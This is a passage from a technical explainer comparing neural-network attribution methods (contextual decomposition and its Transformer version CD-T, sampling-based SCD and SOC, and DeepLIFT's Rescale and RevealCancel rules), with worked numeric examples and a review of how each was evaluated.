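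The allocation rule is one possible cause. Attention uses a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1, and contextual decomposition had no rule for it. Kersten and colleagues credit the phrase with the softmax of its own part and give the complement the rest, so the complement receives the whole interaction term. A softmax of zeros gives equal weights, so a phrase that contributed nothing to the attention scores would still get credit for spreading attention evenly over all positions, and the complement's weights would sum to zero. Only the networks with attention needed this rule, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of attention from that of the rule.

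## Contextual decomposition for image networks and Transformers

Kersten and colleagues' softmax rule has the same form as one that Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions*, had introduced for ReLU units. Their aim was to extend contextual decomposition beyond LSTMs, mainly to convolutional networks, which process images by applying the same small filters at every position. These networks have no gates, but they stack many layers of ReLU units. For each unit, the new rule is

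β′ = ReLU(β)

γ′ = ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(β)

The group gets the output that its part would produce alone, and the complement gets the remainder, including the entire interaction term. So λ = 0, as it is for most gate products in an LSTM, whereas the averaged split gave each side half of the interaction term.

### Dividing the bias

The formulas contain no bias because the method has already divided it between β and γ in the linear step before the ReLU. Each side receives a share in proportion to the absolute size of its weighted sum, so the group's share is

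b × |β| / (|β| + |γ|).

| Example | Parts after dividing the bias | Group's score | Complement's score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 and −2 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| B | 3 and −4 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| C | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

In example C, the group takes a quarter of the bias of −3, which reduces its contribution from 1 to 0.25, and the complement's falls from 3 to 0.75. Both are positive, so the ReLU passes them on unchanged and no interaction is left to assign. When the bias was treated as a fixed threshold, the whole output was interaction, so dividing the bias has the same effect as dividing that interaction with λ = ¼.

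The split preserves the ratio of the two parts when they have the same sign, as here, but not when they have opposite signs. For example, parts of 3 and −2 with a bias of −1 become 2.4 and −2.4.

Image networks also contain max-pooling steps, which keep the largest of several neighbouring values. Singh and colleagues take both parts from the position with the largest total in the real network. Suppose one position holds 3 from the group and −2 from the complement, for a total of 1, and another holds 0 from the group and 2 from the complement, for a total of 2. The second position has the larger total, so the group gets 0 and the complement gets 2. Under the ReLU rule's logic, the group would have received the maximum of its own parts, 3, and the complement −1. The interaction term at this step is −3, and the pooling rule assigns all of it to the group, whereas the ReLU rule would assign it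 to the complement.

### Scores from separate runs

Scores from separate runs need not sum to the output, as with the gate products of an LSTM, because each run assigns the interaction term to the side that is not in focus. In example A, the group scores 3 in its own run. The complement scores ReLU(−2) = 0 in its own run, although it scored −2 as the remainder in the group's run. The two scores sum to 3, but the output is 1. In B, they sum to 3, but the output is 0. In C, the scores are 0.25 and 0.75 in either run, because no interaction is left at the ReLU.

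With three or more groups, the bias causes a mismatch even in a linear layer. For example, three features might contribute 3, −2 and 1 to a layer with a bias of 6. When each feature is scored against the sum of the other two, they receive 4.5, 2 and 3 of the bias, which adds up to 9.5 instead of 6.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Local Interpretation of Transformer Based on Linear Decomposition*, analyse this problem for their own method, which divides a bias-related term at each ReLU. They call a decomposition consistent if a group's score stays the same however the other features are grouped, and they prove that this holds exactly when the scores of separate groups add up to the score of the combined group. Shares based on absolute values are inconsistent, and Yang and colleagues prove that shares based on signed values are the only consistent continuous rule. For the three features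 above, the signed shares would be 9, −6 and 3, which sum to 6. Signed shares become very large when the contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 3 and −2.9 receive 30 and −29 times the bias. Yang and colleagues therefore switch to absolute values in such cases.

### Why the rule changed

Singh and colleagues' first version for image networks kept the averaged split. It performed poorly on VGG-16, a 16-layer network trained to classify photographs in the large ImageNet collection. Fréderic Godin and colleagues independently developed a similar version.

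The evidence for these changes is a figure in the supplement that shows heat maps of the scores for a few photographs, computed with the original rules, the new bias split alone, the new ReLU rule alone, and both changes together. The bias split made the maps less noisy. The ReLU rule removed unrealistically large scores from areas that the researchers judged should not have influenced the decision. They report no measurement of either improvement. The changes had little effect on their smaller models, for film reviews (SST) and handwritten digits (MNIST). This is unsurprising for the reviews, since that model was an LSTM, whose gates use sigmoid and tanh rather than ReLU.

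Judging by eye which areas should matter is risky. The same paper reports that VGG-16's recognition of a hockey puck depended partly on the player's skates. Someone who expected only the puck to matter might have mistaken a high score on the skates for an error of the method. Scores far larger than the network's own outputs are a better reason to suspect an error, and the figure lists the smallest and largest values for each version.

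### How cancelling parts build up

A unit that outputs zero can still pass on two large parts that cancel. In example B, the new rule sends parts of 3 and −3 to the next layer. If a unit in that layer adds up four such outputs, its parts are 12 and −12, and the ReLU rule passes them on at full size even though the real activations are all zero.

The averaged split has the same weakness, and it also creates cancelling parts where the new rule creates none. If the group contributes −4 and the complement 3, the unit again outputs zero. The averaged split gives them −1.5 and 1.5, while the new rule gives both zero, because a group that only lowers a unit's sum produces no output alone. If a unit in the next layer adds four of these outputs, each with a weight of −2, its parts under the averaged split are 12 and −12. After the ReLU, the group has a score of 6, although every unit involved outputs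 zero.

The change may have helped because, under the new rule, β passes through the layers almost as if the group were the network's only input, so it should usually stay within the range of ordinary activations. The match is not exact, because the bias shares and max-pooling choices still depend on the complement. Under the averaged split, β does not correspond to any input the network could receive. But γ can still grow under either rule, since it has to offset β wherever their sum is small.

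Large offsetting numbers also cause a practical problem. Computers store a limited number of digits, so they lose accuracy when they subtract one large number from another. Yang and colleagues report that Singh and colleagues' method failed on IMDB, a set of long film reviews, because precision errors accumulated.

### Building a hierarchy

The main purpose of the 2018 paper was to find groups worth scoring. A sentence of 20 words has 210 possible phrases, and an image has vastly more patches. Agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD) searches for the important ones step by step:

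- It scores every single feature.
- It adds the highest-scoring groups to the hierarchy.
- It extends each of these groups by one neighbouring word or pixel and ranks the extended groups by how much the score changed.
- It repeats the last two steps until, for text, it has included the whole sentence.

In the paper's illustration, "not very good", the method first joins "very" and "good" into a strongly positive phrase, then adds "not", which makes the whole phrase negative.

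Giving the interaction to the complement suits this search because, as with negation in LSTMs, interactions then appear only when groups merge. In example A, the two sides score 3 and 0 separately and 1 when merged. Subtracting the separate scores from the merged score leaves −2, which is I. However, the published algorithm subtracts only the score of the group it is extending, so a new word with a strong score of its own can rank high without interacting with the group. Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, define the interaction score as the combined group's score minus the scores of both original groups, which would also remove the new word's own score.

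Eleven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning class compared ACD with integrated gradients, occlusion, and contextual decomposition without the hierarchy (CD). In one task, they saw explanations from two models and had to pick the more accurate model. The worse model was a copy of the other with some weights shuffled. For film reviews, only ACD and CD beat guessing, and the difference between them was not significant. For ImageNet, only ACD beat guessing, but its lead over the other methods was not significant, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.15. The students also ranked the methods by how much each made them trust the model, and they ranked ACD significantly higher than the others on both datasets.

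The study tests the hierarchy but not the ReLU rule, because ACD and plain contextual decomposition used the same scores and differed in how they presented them. No student saw scores from the averaged split on an image network. If anything, the ImageNet result shows that the new scores helped little with this task without the hierarchy.

Another experiment did vary the scores, replacing contextual decomposition with occlusion in the same search. Singh and colleagues altered images of digits slightly so that the network misclassified them, then compared the order in which pixels joined the hierarchy before and after the change. The correlations were 0.59 to 0.76 with contextual decomposition and 0.13 to 0.26 with occlusion. This is evidence that contextual decomposition's scores are more stable than occlusion's, but the experiment did not test the effect of the averaged split.

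### Two sets of rules for Transformers

In Transformers, the networks behind current language models, interaction terms must also be divided in three places. Attention heads multiply computed values by one another and apply a softmax. Feed-forward layers usually use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. LayerNorm rescales each vector of activations to a standard spread, so every entry depends on all the others.

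*Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers* (Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2024) introduced contextual decomposition for Transformers (CD-T). For this first version, the paper returned to the averaged split for ReLU and referred to earlier work for other activation functions. In attention, CD-T split only the values (the vectors that a head collects from other positions) and left the attention weights whole. Hsu and colleagues did this because it was easier to implement and gave reliable results.

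The revised version, by Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, follows a general principle close to the solo ReLU rule. Whatever depends solely on β goes to the group, and everything else goes to the complement. It applies this three times within each head:

- **Attention scores:** the group gets the product of its own parts of the query and the key, the two vectors whose match determines how much one position draws from another.
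- **Attention weights:** the group gets the softmax of its own part of the scores.
- **Output:** the group gets its own weights times its own values.

Suppose an attention head weights two positions, and the complement alone determines their scores, 2 and 0. The softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The group contributes only a value of 4 at the first position. The first version credits the group with 0.88 × 4 = 3.52. The revised version uses the group's own scores, which are both 0, so both weights are 0.5 and the group's credit is 0.5 × 4 = 2. The complement gets the other 1.52 because its scores raise the weight on the group's value from 0.5 to 0.88.

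Neither version includes a formula for GELU or LayerNorm. The choice for GELU is similar to the one for ReLU. With the parts from example A, the solo rule gives 3.00 and −2.15, and the averaged split gives 1.94 and −1.10.

Applying the principle literally to LayerNorm could give a group far too much credit. For example, LayerNorm turns the vector (4, −4) into (1, −1). If the group contributed (0.1, −0.1) to that vector, applying LayerNorm to the group's part alone also gives (1, −1), so the group would get all the credit despite supplying only a fortieth of the input. Treating the full vector's scaling factor as a constant instead gives the group (0.025, −0.025), a fortieth of the output.

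Yang and colleagues take that second course and also treat attention weights as constants. To check whether this discards anything important, they made the same simplification in integrated gradients, deleted the 20% of words with the highest scores, and measured how far the model's confidence fell. On the two film-review datasets, it fell further with the simplified scores than with the full ones, by about 2 points on SST and about 15 on IMDB. In translation, the simplified scores did very slightly worse.

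To prevent β and γ from cancelling when they have opposite signs, the revised CD-T also sets one of them to zero and the other to their sum. The appendix presents this as a fix for numerical instability, but it is also an allocation rule. In example A, it replaces the scores 3 and −2 with either 1 and 0 or 0 and 1, and the appendix does not specify which side gets the 1. The group's score corresponds to λ = 1 in the first case and λ = 1.5 in the second.

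### Finding circuits

CD-T is mainly used to find circuits, small sets of internal components that carry out a particular task. The "group" is one attention head's output minus its average over a set of comparison texts, and the complement starts as that average. The method carries both parts forward to a target, which is first the model's output and then the heads already selected. For internal targets, it ranks heads by the total size of β divided by the total size of γ. This ranking depends on the allocation rule. For a target with example A's values, the ratio is 1.5 under the solo rule and 2 under the averaged split.

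The solo rule also applies less naturally to attention heads than to phrases, because a phrase can occur alone but a head's deviation from its average never does. Suppose a ReLU unit receives 5 from the complement and −1 from the head. The head lowers the unit's output from 5 to 4, but its solo score is ReLU(−1) = 0.

The first version of CD-T found a circuit of 30 attention heads in a model that reads prostate cancer reports. The circuit recovered 46.0% of the full model's score for the correct class. Path patching, which replaces a head's output and reruns the network, found a circuit that recovered 41.9%, but with only 18 heads, so the comparison is uneven. CD-T took about half as long as path patching.

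The revised version was tested on three tasks for which researchers had already worked out circuits by hand. One task is to complete "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". CD-T's rankings scored 97% on average, where 100% means that every head in the manual circuit ranks above every other head. CD-T took seconds, while ACDC, an older automated method, often took hours. EAP, a gradient-based method, took about as long as CD-T and scored slightly lower on two of the tasks.

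CD-T also needed fewer heads than EAP to match the full model's performance, but the manual circuits did better than both at equal size. The abstract describes the circuits as 80% more faithful than random ones, but the test measured whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better than at least 80% of random circuits, which is a weaker claim.

These results show that CD-T can rank heads quickly and well. But Hsu and colleagues tested the two versions on different models and tasks, so the results don't show which allocation rule is better. One of the three later tasks used a model with no feed-forward layers, so the treatment of GELU could not have affected the result on that task.

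The ranking also ignores whether a head helps or hinders the task. Hsu and colleagues see this as an advantage because it lets them find heads that work against the correct answer. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which uses CD-T to adapt language models to languages with little training data, treats it as a flaw because the ranking can select heads that are irrelevant to the task or push towards the wrong label. It also develops a variant that does not need specially written comparison texts, such as the same sentences with other names or years.

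## Averaging the split over other contexts

When Murdoch and colleagues introduced contextual decomposition, they criticised earlier methods for including information about the whole document in their phrase scores. In *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2019) make much the same criticism of contextual decomposition. The β part is supposed to be the phrase's own contribution, so in their view it should not change when the surrounding words change. They call this property context independence.

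Their argument concerns the usual measure of interaction, the score of two phrases together minus their separate scores. This remainder equals the interaction only if neither separate score includes part of it. Under the averaged split, the two sides of example A score 2 and −1 separately and 1 together. The remainder is 0, although I is −2, because each separate score includes half of I. In an LSTM, the remainder contains only the cross terms from gate products.

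### Where the context gets in

In the averaged split, β′ depends on γ through the term ½[σ(β + γ) − σ(γ)], which is half of what the group adds when the complement is already present. The solo rule for image networks, ReLU(β), has no γ term, but its result still depends on γ because the group's share of the bias, assigned one step earlier, is b × |β| / (|β| + |γ|). In example C, where β = 1 and b = −3, the group scores 0.25 when γ is 3. If γ were 1, the group would take half of the bias, leaving it with −0.5 before the ReLU and a score of 0. If γ were 9, it would score 0.7.

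No complete rule can make the group's score and the complement's score each independent of the other part of the input, because a ReLU's output cannot be written as a function of β plus a function of γ. Without a bias, the solo rule makes the group's score independent of the context, but the complement's score still depends on the group.

### Sampling and Contextual Decomposition

The solo rule asks what the phrase does when everything else is absent. Jin and colleagues treat the other words as unknown instead, and average over contexts in which the phrase could plausibly appear. Their first method, Sampling and Contextual Decomposition (SCD), does this at every activation function:

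1. A language model trained on the classifier's training texts writes new words around the phrase, replacing up to N words on each side. The phrase and any more distant words stay as they were.
2. The classifier processes each new sentence, and SCD records the total input, h, that reaches each activation function.
3. For each recorded h, SCD subtracts the phrase's part and computes σ(h) − σ(h − β), which is the phrase's removal score in that context.
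4. The mean of these differences is β′.

Sentences from the training data could also serve as contexts, but most longer phrases rarely occur there, so the method needs a language model.

Suppose that in example A the sampled contexts make γ equal to −2, 0 or 2 equally often. The group's part is 3 throughout.

| γ | h | Removal score, σ(h) − σ(h − 3) | Averaged split | Solo rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
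| −2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean | 3 | 7/3 | 8/3 | 3 |

SCD gives the group 7/3 whichever of the three contexts is the real one. This is less than 8/3, the mean of the averaged split, because SCD also drops the half of the old formula that measured the solo effect.

In the real example A, where γ is −2, a score of 7/3 leaves −4/3 for the complement and corresponds to λ = ⅓. If the real γ were 2, the unit would be linear over the whole range. There would be no interaction to share, so every rule in the λ family would give the group 3 and the complement 2. SCD would still give the group 7/3, so the complement would have to get 8/3 to keep the sum at 5. That 8/3 includes ⅔ that belongs to the group in this sentence, which SCD shifts to the complement because of what would have happened in a different sentence.

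In a deep network, the average is also less exact than the formula suggests. The β that reaches a later layer is already a mean over contexts, while each recorded h comes from one sentence, so subtracting β from h does not give exactly what the unit would have received without the phrase. For softmax and LayerNorm, Jin and colleagues do not split the normalising factor when the phrase is short, because they assume a short phrase hardly affects it. They report that this improved the results.

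### Sampling and Occlusion

The second method, Sampling and Occlusion (SOC), needs no rules for individual layers. Suppose SOC is used to score "very" in "The film is very interesting" with N = 1. A language model generates replacements for "is" and "interesting". The classifier then scores each new sentence twice, once as it stands and once with a padding token (a meaningless filler) in place of "very". The score of "very" is the mean difference between the two outputs. For a model consisting of a single ReLU unit, SOC and SCD give the same score.

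SOC averages leave-one-out scores over sampled contexts, and it works for any model one can run. With the 20 samples per phrase that Jin and colleagues used, scoring one phrase takes 40 runs of the classifier, while contextual decomposition needs a single pass.

### The 2019 comparison

Jin and colleagues tested the methods on LSTMs and on BERT, an early Transformer that they trained further for each task. One task was to classify the sentiment of film reviews in SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Another was TACRED, in which the model names the relation between two entities in a sentence, such as two people being siblings. They drew 20 samples with N = 10.

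The table gives the correlation between each method's scores and people's sentiment ratings for SST-2 phrases, and between the scores and the coefficients of a linear model for TACRED words. CD is contextual decomposition with the averaged split, and ACD is the version with the solo rule and divided bias. Direct Feed runs the classifier on the phrase alone and uses its output as the score. GradSHAP uses gradients to estimate Shapley values.

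| Method | SST-2 phrases, BERT | SST-2 phrases, LSTM | TACRED words, BERT | TACRED words, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.408 | 0.490 | 0.765 | 0.576 |
| Direct Feed | 0.489 | 0.559 | 0.199 | 0.577 |
| GradSHAP | 0.599 | 0.540 | 0.297 | 0.665 |
| CD | 0.307 | 0.473 | 0.005 | 0.651 |
| ACD | 0.370 | 0.186 | 0.203 | 0.029 |
| SCD | 0.602 | 0.566 | 0.798 | 0.682 |
| SOC | 0.663 | 0.565 | 0.798 | 0.735 |

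SCD and SOC score highest in every column, though often narrowly. CD trails them by much more on BERT than on the LSTMs, and ACD is far behind on both. But neither CD nor ACD had published rules for attention in 2019, so their BERT scores depend on how Jin and colleagues extended them. Comparing leave-one-out with SOC best isolates the effect of averaging over contexts, since the two differ only in the sampling. Averaging raised the correlation by 0.25 for SST-2 phrases on BERT, and by 0.03 to 0.16 in the other columns.

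Context independence alone doesn't explain the ranking. Direct Feed doesn't depend on the real context at all, yet on TACRED with BERT it did far worse than leave-one-out, which depends on every word of it. GradSHAP also depends on the context, and it came within 0.003 of SCD on BERT's phrases. ACD did much worse than CD on both LSTMs, although its solo rule lets less of the context into the score than CD's averaged split does.

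Giving the network complete sentences also seems to matter. Filling the context with sampled words gave better correlations than filling it with padding. In another test, Jin and colleagues trained an LSTM on ordinary reviews together with isolated words that had the wrong labels. It classified reviews as accurately as before, but Direct Feed's correlation for words fell to −0.38, while SCD and SOC stayed above 0.60. Direct Feed arguably described correctly how this network handles isolated words, but that is of little use for understanding how it processes sentences. The same objection applies to the solo rule, which also evaluates a phrase's part in an otherwise empty network.

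### What the correlations reward

Neither yardstick measures faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model. Sarpong and Commey note that researchers studying text models often confuse faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. Sentiment ratings record how people read a phrase, and the network may process it differently. For example, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained a BERT model to answer multiple-choice questions about a text and then replaced the questions with blanks. The model still chose the same answer 64.0% of the time. Faithful scores for that model would often give the question little weight, and would look wrong to anyone who assumed that the model uses the question as a person would.

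A more specific problem is that the linear model's fixed coefficients favour any method whose scores for a word hardly vary between sentences. One variant that Jin and colleagues tried used contexts from the training texts instead of sampled ones. It had the highest correlation in four of the six word comparisons, reaching 0.909 for an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, where SOC had 0.768. This result would be expected if the test favours averages over the training data, which the linear model's coefficients also summarise.

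Jin and colleagues partly checked for this by averaging each method's scores over all occurrences of a word or phrase in the SST-2 test set. CD's correlation for words rose from 0.233 to 0.364 on BERT and from 0.623 to 0.696 on the LSTM, while SOC's barely changed on BERT (0.627 to 0.628) and rose slightly on the LSTM (0.723 to 0.743). Averaging the scores afterwards therefore closed about half of the gap between CD and SOC on the LSTM and about a third of it on BERT. The check is weak for rare words and long phrases, which may occur only once in the test set, so that averaging has no effect.

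People who ranked the explanations by how much each one made them trust the model also preferred SOC on SST-2 and SCD on TACRED. These rankings again measure how convincing the explanations are.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PE*, later used a different test to compare their own method with SOC and others. They removed the highest-scoring words from a sentence and measured how far the model's confidence fell. Their method, which relies partly on plain leave-one-out in the real sentence, did better than SOC and took half the time. But this test favours methods that use leave-one-out, because it also removes words from the real sentence. Ju and colleagues show that any of three methods can come out best, depending on how such a test alters the text.

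### One prediction or many

N determines what SOC measures. With N = 0, SOC is ordinary leave-one-out and measures the phrase's effect in this sentence. When N equals the sentence length, the phrase gets the same expected score in every sentence that contains it. At N = 10, the language model may replace everything in a short review except the phrase.

For some purposes, a phrase's average importance across contexts is what matters. Singh and colleagues had already averaged ACD's scores over all occurrences of a phrase to list the phrases that mattered most to their model. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, used SOC to study a BERT model that flagged hate speech on the social network Gab. On average, names of groups, such as "muslim" and "mexican", were among the words that counted most towards a hate speech label. The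 model also flagged a newspaper sentence about ethnic hatred in Africa that contained the word "black".

Kennedy and colleagues then retrained the model with a penalty on the SOC scores of 25 such words. On *New York Times* articles that mention these groups and contain no hate speech outside quotations, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 90.1% with a strong penalty. F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 67.9 to 66.7 for hate speech detection on Gab. Deleting the words gave nearly the same accuracy on the articles, but F1 on Gab fell to 63.4. Because SOC averages over contexts, the penalty discourages the model from treating a group's name as hateful in general but still lets it learn which contexts make the name part of an insult.

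Why the model flagged one particular post is a different question. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness as accuracy about the model's behaviour for a particular input, and by that standard the 7/3 in the linear context is wrong. A score that changes with the context may reflect a real change in how the network uses the phrase. Ju and colleagues make this point about a related test, under which a method is unreliable if its scores differ between two similar sentences.

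*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared averaged and per-sentence Shapley-based scores for a network's learned internal features. Across 100 sentences, the per-sentence scores better matched the direction of a feature's effect. They also seemed better at ranking features by importance, but that advantage disappeared when the comparison included only features that were active in the sentence. The paper averaged finished scores, whereas SCD averages inside the network, but SCD could lose the same kind of information.

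*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which studies language models' explanations of their own answers, proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. This is a reason to look beyond the single input, but the paper tests the idea on nearby variations of a question, which would support a small N better than a large one.

Full context independence therefore seems too strong a requirement for explaining a single prediction, and the argument about interactions doesn't require it. For the remainder to measure the interaction between two phrases, their scores must be independent of each other, but they can depend on the rest of the sentence. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this and show how to hold chosen words fixed while sampling the others. With "not" held fixed, for example, "interesting" gets a negative score, because removing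 it makes the sentence less negative.

One can also measure how much a score depends on its context instead of averaging over contexts. *Can I trust you more?* (2018) reports context-dependent and context-free explanations separately. In a network that predicts where proteins bind to DNA, its method detected an interaction among the six letters of a known binding pattern 94 times, and the effect was positive every time. This consistency is a finding about the network that SOC's averaging would not reveal, because it produces a single score whether or not the effect varies across contexts.

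Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*, use the dependence as their measure of interaction. They remove one group of words, measure how much another group's score changes, do the same with the groups swapped, and add the two changes. In example A with leave-one-out scores, removing the complement changes the group's score from 1 to 3, and removing the group changes the complement's from −2 to 0. The sum is 4, twice the size of I.

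Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, keep the sign and the direction. They split a feature's score into the score it would get if it were the only feature present and the amount each other feature adds. For the averaged split in example A, this divides the group's score of 2 into 3 from the group alone and −1 from the complement's influence, and the complement's score of −1 into 0 from the complement alone and −1 from the group's influence. The four numbers still sum to the output of 1, and a reader can see how much of each score depends on the other side.

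## DeepLIFT: sharing in proportion or by sign

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, scores every input feature in one backward pass, whereas contextual decomposition needs a separate pass for every phrase and methods that sample contexts need dozens. A group's DeepLIFT score is the sum of its features' scores. DeepLIFT has two alternative rules for activation functions, Rescale and RevealCancel, which divide the interaction term differently.

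### Multipliers and the chain rule

The user first runs the network on a baseline input. Every unit then has two values, one for the actual input and one for the baseline, and DeepLIFT works with the difference between them, Δ. The contribution of a unit x to a later unit t, C(x→t), is the part of Δt that the method credits to Δx. Completeness, or summation-to-delta, requires all contributions to t to sum to Δt. Dividing a contribution by Δx gives the multiplier:

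m(x→t) = C(x→t) / Δx.

A multiplier resembles a derivative but describes a finite change. It also follows a chain rule. To find the multiplier from an input x to the output z, one multiplies along each path through the hidden units yⱼ and adds the results:

m(x→z) = Σⱼ m(x→yⱼ) × m(yⱼ→z).

DeepLIFT therefore needs a rule only for each kind of step. If the scores are complete at every step, they are complete for the whole network. This is because the contributions to each hidden unit sum to its Δ, and these Δs times their multipliers sum to Δz.

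In a linear step, the multiplier is the weight, and the bias never gets a score because it cancels out of the difference. The unit with a bias of −10 outputs 1 when its input is 11. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 11 to the input and leaves −10 for the bias, while DeepLIFT gives the input 1.

### Rescale: one multiplier for every input

An activation function has a single input, the unit's sum, so completeness fixes its multiplier:

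m = Δoutput / Δinput = [σ(β + γ + b) − σ(b)] / (β + γ).

The Rescale rule applies this multiplier to every input to the unit, so the group gets mβ and the complement gets mγ. When the sum is very close to its baseline value, the ratio approaches 0/0, so the method uses the derivative instead.

| Example | Δinput | Δoutput | m | Group's score | Complement's score | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
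| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Rescale has no fixed sharing fraction. In C, λ is the group's share of the total input, and the scores match those from Singh and colleagues' image rule, which divides the bias. λ jumps from one extreme to the other between A and B, which differ only in γ (−2 in one and −4 in the other).

The jump happens at γ = −3. At −2.99 the scores are 3 and −2.99, and at −3.01 they are both zero, while the unit's output changes only from 0.01 to 0. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend differences from a baseline partly because they avoid the jumps of gradients. They do avoid them for a unit with one input, but not for opposing inputs when the baseline sum lies exactly at ReLU's bend, because Rescale's multiplier is then 1 or 0, just like the gradient. With a bias slightly above or below zero, the scores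 change steeply instead of jumping.

Rescale solves the redundancy problem that leave-one-out cannot. In the network whose output reaches its maximum when either of two inputs is on, a ReLU unit takes 1 minus the two inputs, and the network subtracts the unit's output from 1. When both inputs turn on, the unit's sum falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so m is ½ and each input gets half of the increase in the network's output.

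Its weakness shows in example B, where it assigns zero to both words even though "good" pushed the unit up by 3 and "not" pushed it down by 4.

### RevealCancel: two sets, divided by sign

Shrikumar and colleagues demonstrate a related failure with a network that computes the smaller of two inputs. A ReLU unit takes the first input minus the second, and the network subtracts the unit's output from the first input. With inputs of 3 and 2, the ReLU unit is the same as in example A, and Rescale attributes 3 of its output to the first input and −2 to the second. After the subtraction, the first input's share of the network's output is 3 − 3 = 0 and the second's is 0 − (−2) = 2. Rescale always gives the smaller input all the credit, although the minimum depends on both.

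RevealCancel is their remedy. At each unit it adds up the positive weighted differences, P, and the negative ones, N, and applies contextual decomposition's averaged split to these two sets instead of to group and complement. The positive set gets

½[σ(P + b) − σ(b)] + ½[σ(P + N + b) − σ(N + b)],

and the negative set gets the rest of Δoutput. Each set then divides its total among its members in proportion to their inputs. The examples come out as follows:

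| Example | P | N | Group's score | Complement's score | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| B | 3 | −4 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The scores in A split the minimum of 3 and 2 evenly, giving 3 − 2 = 1 to the first input and 1 to the second.

In A and B the group is the only positive input and the complement the only negative one, so dividing the inputs by sign is the same as dividing them by group membership. In C both inputs are positive, so the rule puts them in one set and divides the output of 1 between them in the ratio 1 to 3. Contextual decomposition still separates them by group membership and gives each 0.5.

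The two rules can also differ when the parts have opposite signs. Suppose the complement's −2 in example A consists of one feature that contributes −5 and another that contributes 3. The positive contributions now sum to 6 and the negative ones to −5, and RevealCancel gives them effects of 3.5 and −2.5. The group supplies 3 of the 6, so it gets half of the 3.5, or 1.75. The complement gets the other half plus the −2.5, or −0.75. Rescale still gives the group 3 and the complement −2.

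In B, the unit's output equals its baseline value, so the difference is zero, which RevealCancel has divided into 1.5 and −1.5. A contribution of zero has no sign, so DeepLIFT can't use sign to place it in one of the two sets at the next unit. It instead connects the unit to both sets, with half its weight to each, so that credit can still reach the cancelled inputs. The two parts add nothing to the size of either set, so cancelling parts can't affect how later units divide their outputs, whereas in contextual decomposition they can.

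Hiding cancelled inputs is sometimes better. If a ReLU unit responds only above some threshold, and everything below it is noise, both sides should score zero. Rescale gives both zero, while RevealCancel may score each side for the effect it would have had without the other.

### Digits and DNA

The paper compares the rules on two tasks. In the first, a convolutional network classified handwritten digits from MNIST with 99.2% accuracy. The researchers wanted to turn one digit into another by erasing pixels, such as an 8 into a 3 or a 6. They scored every pixel for both classes, subtracted one score from the other, and erased the pixels that most favoured the original digit, up to 157 (20% of the image). They then measured how far the log-odds moved towards the new digit on 1,000 test images.

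RevealCancel moved the log-odds furthest among the backpropagation methods, and using Rescale in some layers made the results worse. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, so the paper concludes that saturation and thresholds cause few problems on MNIST. RevealCancel's lead therefore probably comes from how it treats opposing inputs. However, the test covered only one network, and it replaced erased pixels with the same black baseline that DeepLIFT used.

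The second task used artificial DNA, so the researchers knew what the network should find. They generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of the short patterns that two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, bind to. The sequences were split equally among those with both patterns, only GATA1's, only TAL1's, and neither. A network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer learned to answer three yes-or-no questions: whether both patterns were present, whether GATA1's was, and whether TAL1's was.

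For the "both present" question, each pattern matters only together with the other, much as in example C or the minimum network. In sequences that contained both, gradient times input, integrated gradients and Rescale occasionally gave a strong TAL1 match a score of zero or less. RevealCancel and guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, never did. However, guided backpropagation also gave TAL1 patterns positive scores for the GATA1 question, where they are irrelevant.

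Using RevealCancel throughout the network gave noisy scores here, unlike on MNIST. The scores were cleanest with Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected one, so crediting cancelled inputs helped in the fully connected layer but not in the convolutional layers. Shrikumar and colleagues think this is because convolutional units act as pattern detectors, and the input to an inactive detector is mostly noise.

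Rescale is the more common choice in practice. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) describes a software package that uses Rescale by default and offers RevealCancel as an option.

### One-part and two-part Shapley values

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) describes both Rescale and RevealCancel as k-partition approximations. Such an approximation divides a unit's inputs into k sets, computes the exact Shapley value of each set (its average effect over all orders of adding the sets), and shares that value within the set in proportion to the inputs. Rescale uses one set, which therefore gets the whole Δoutput. RevealCancel uses two sets, split at zero.

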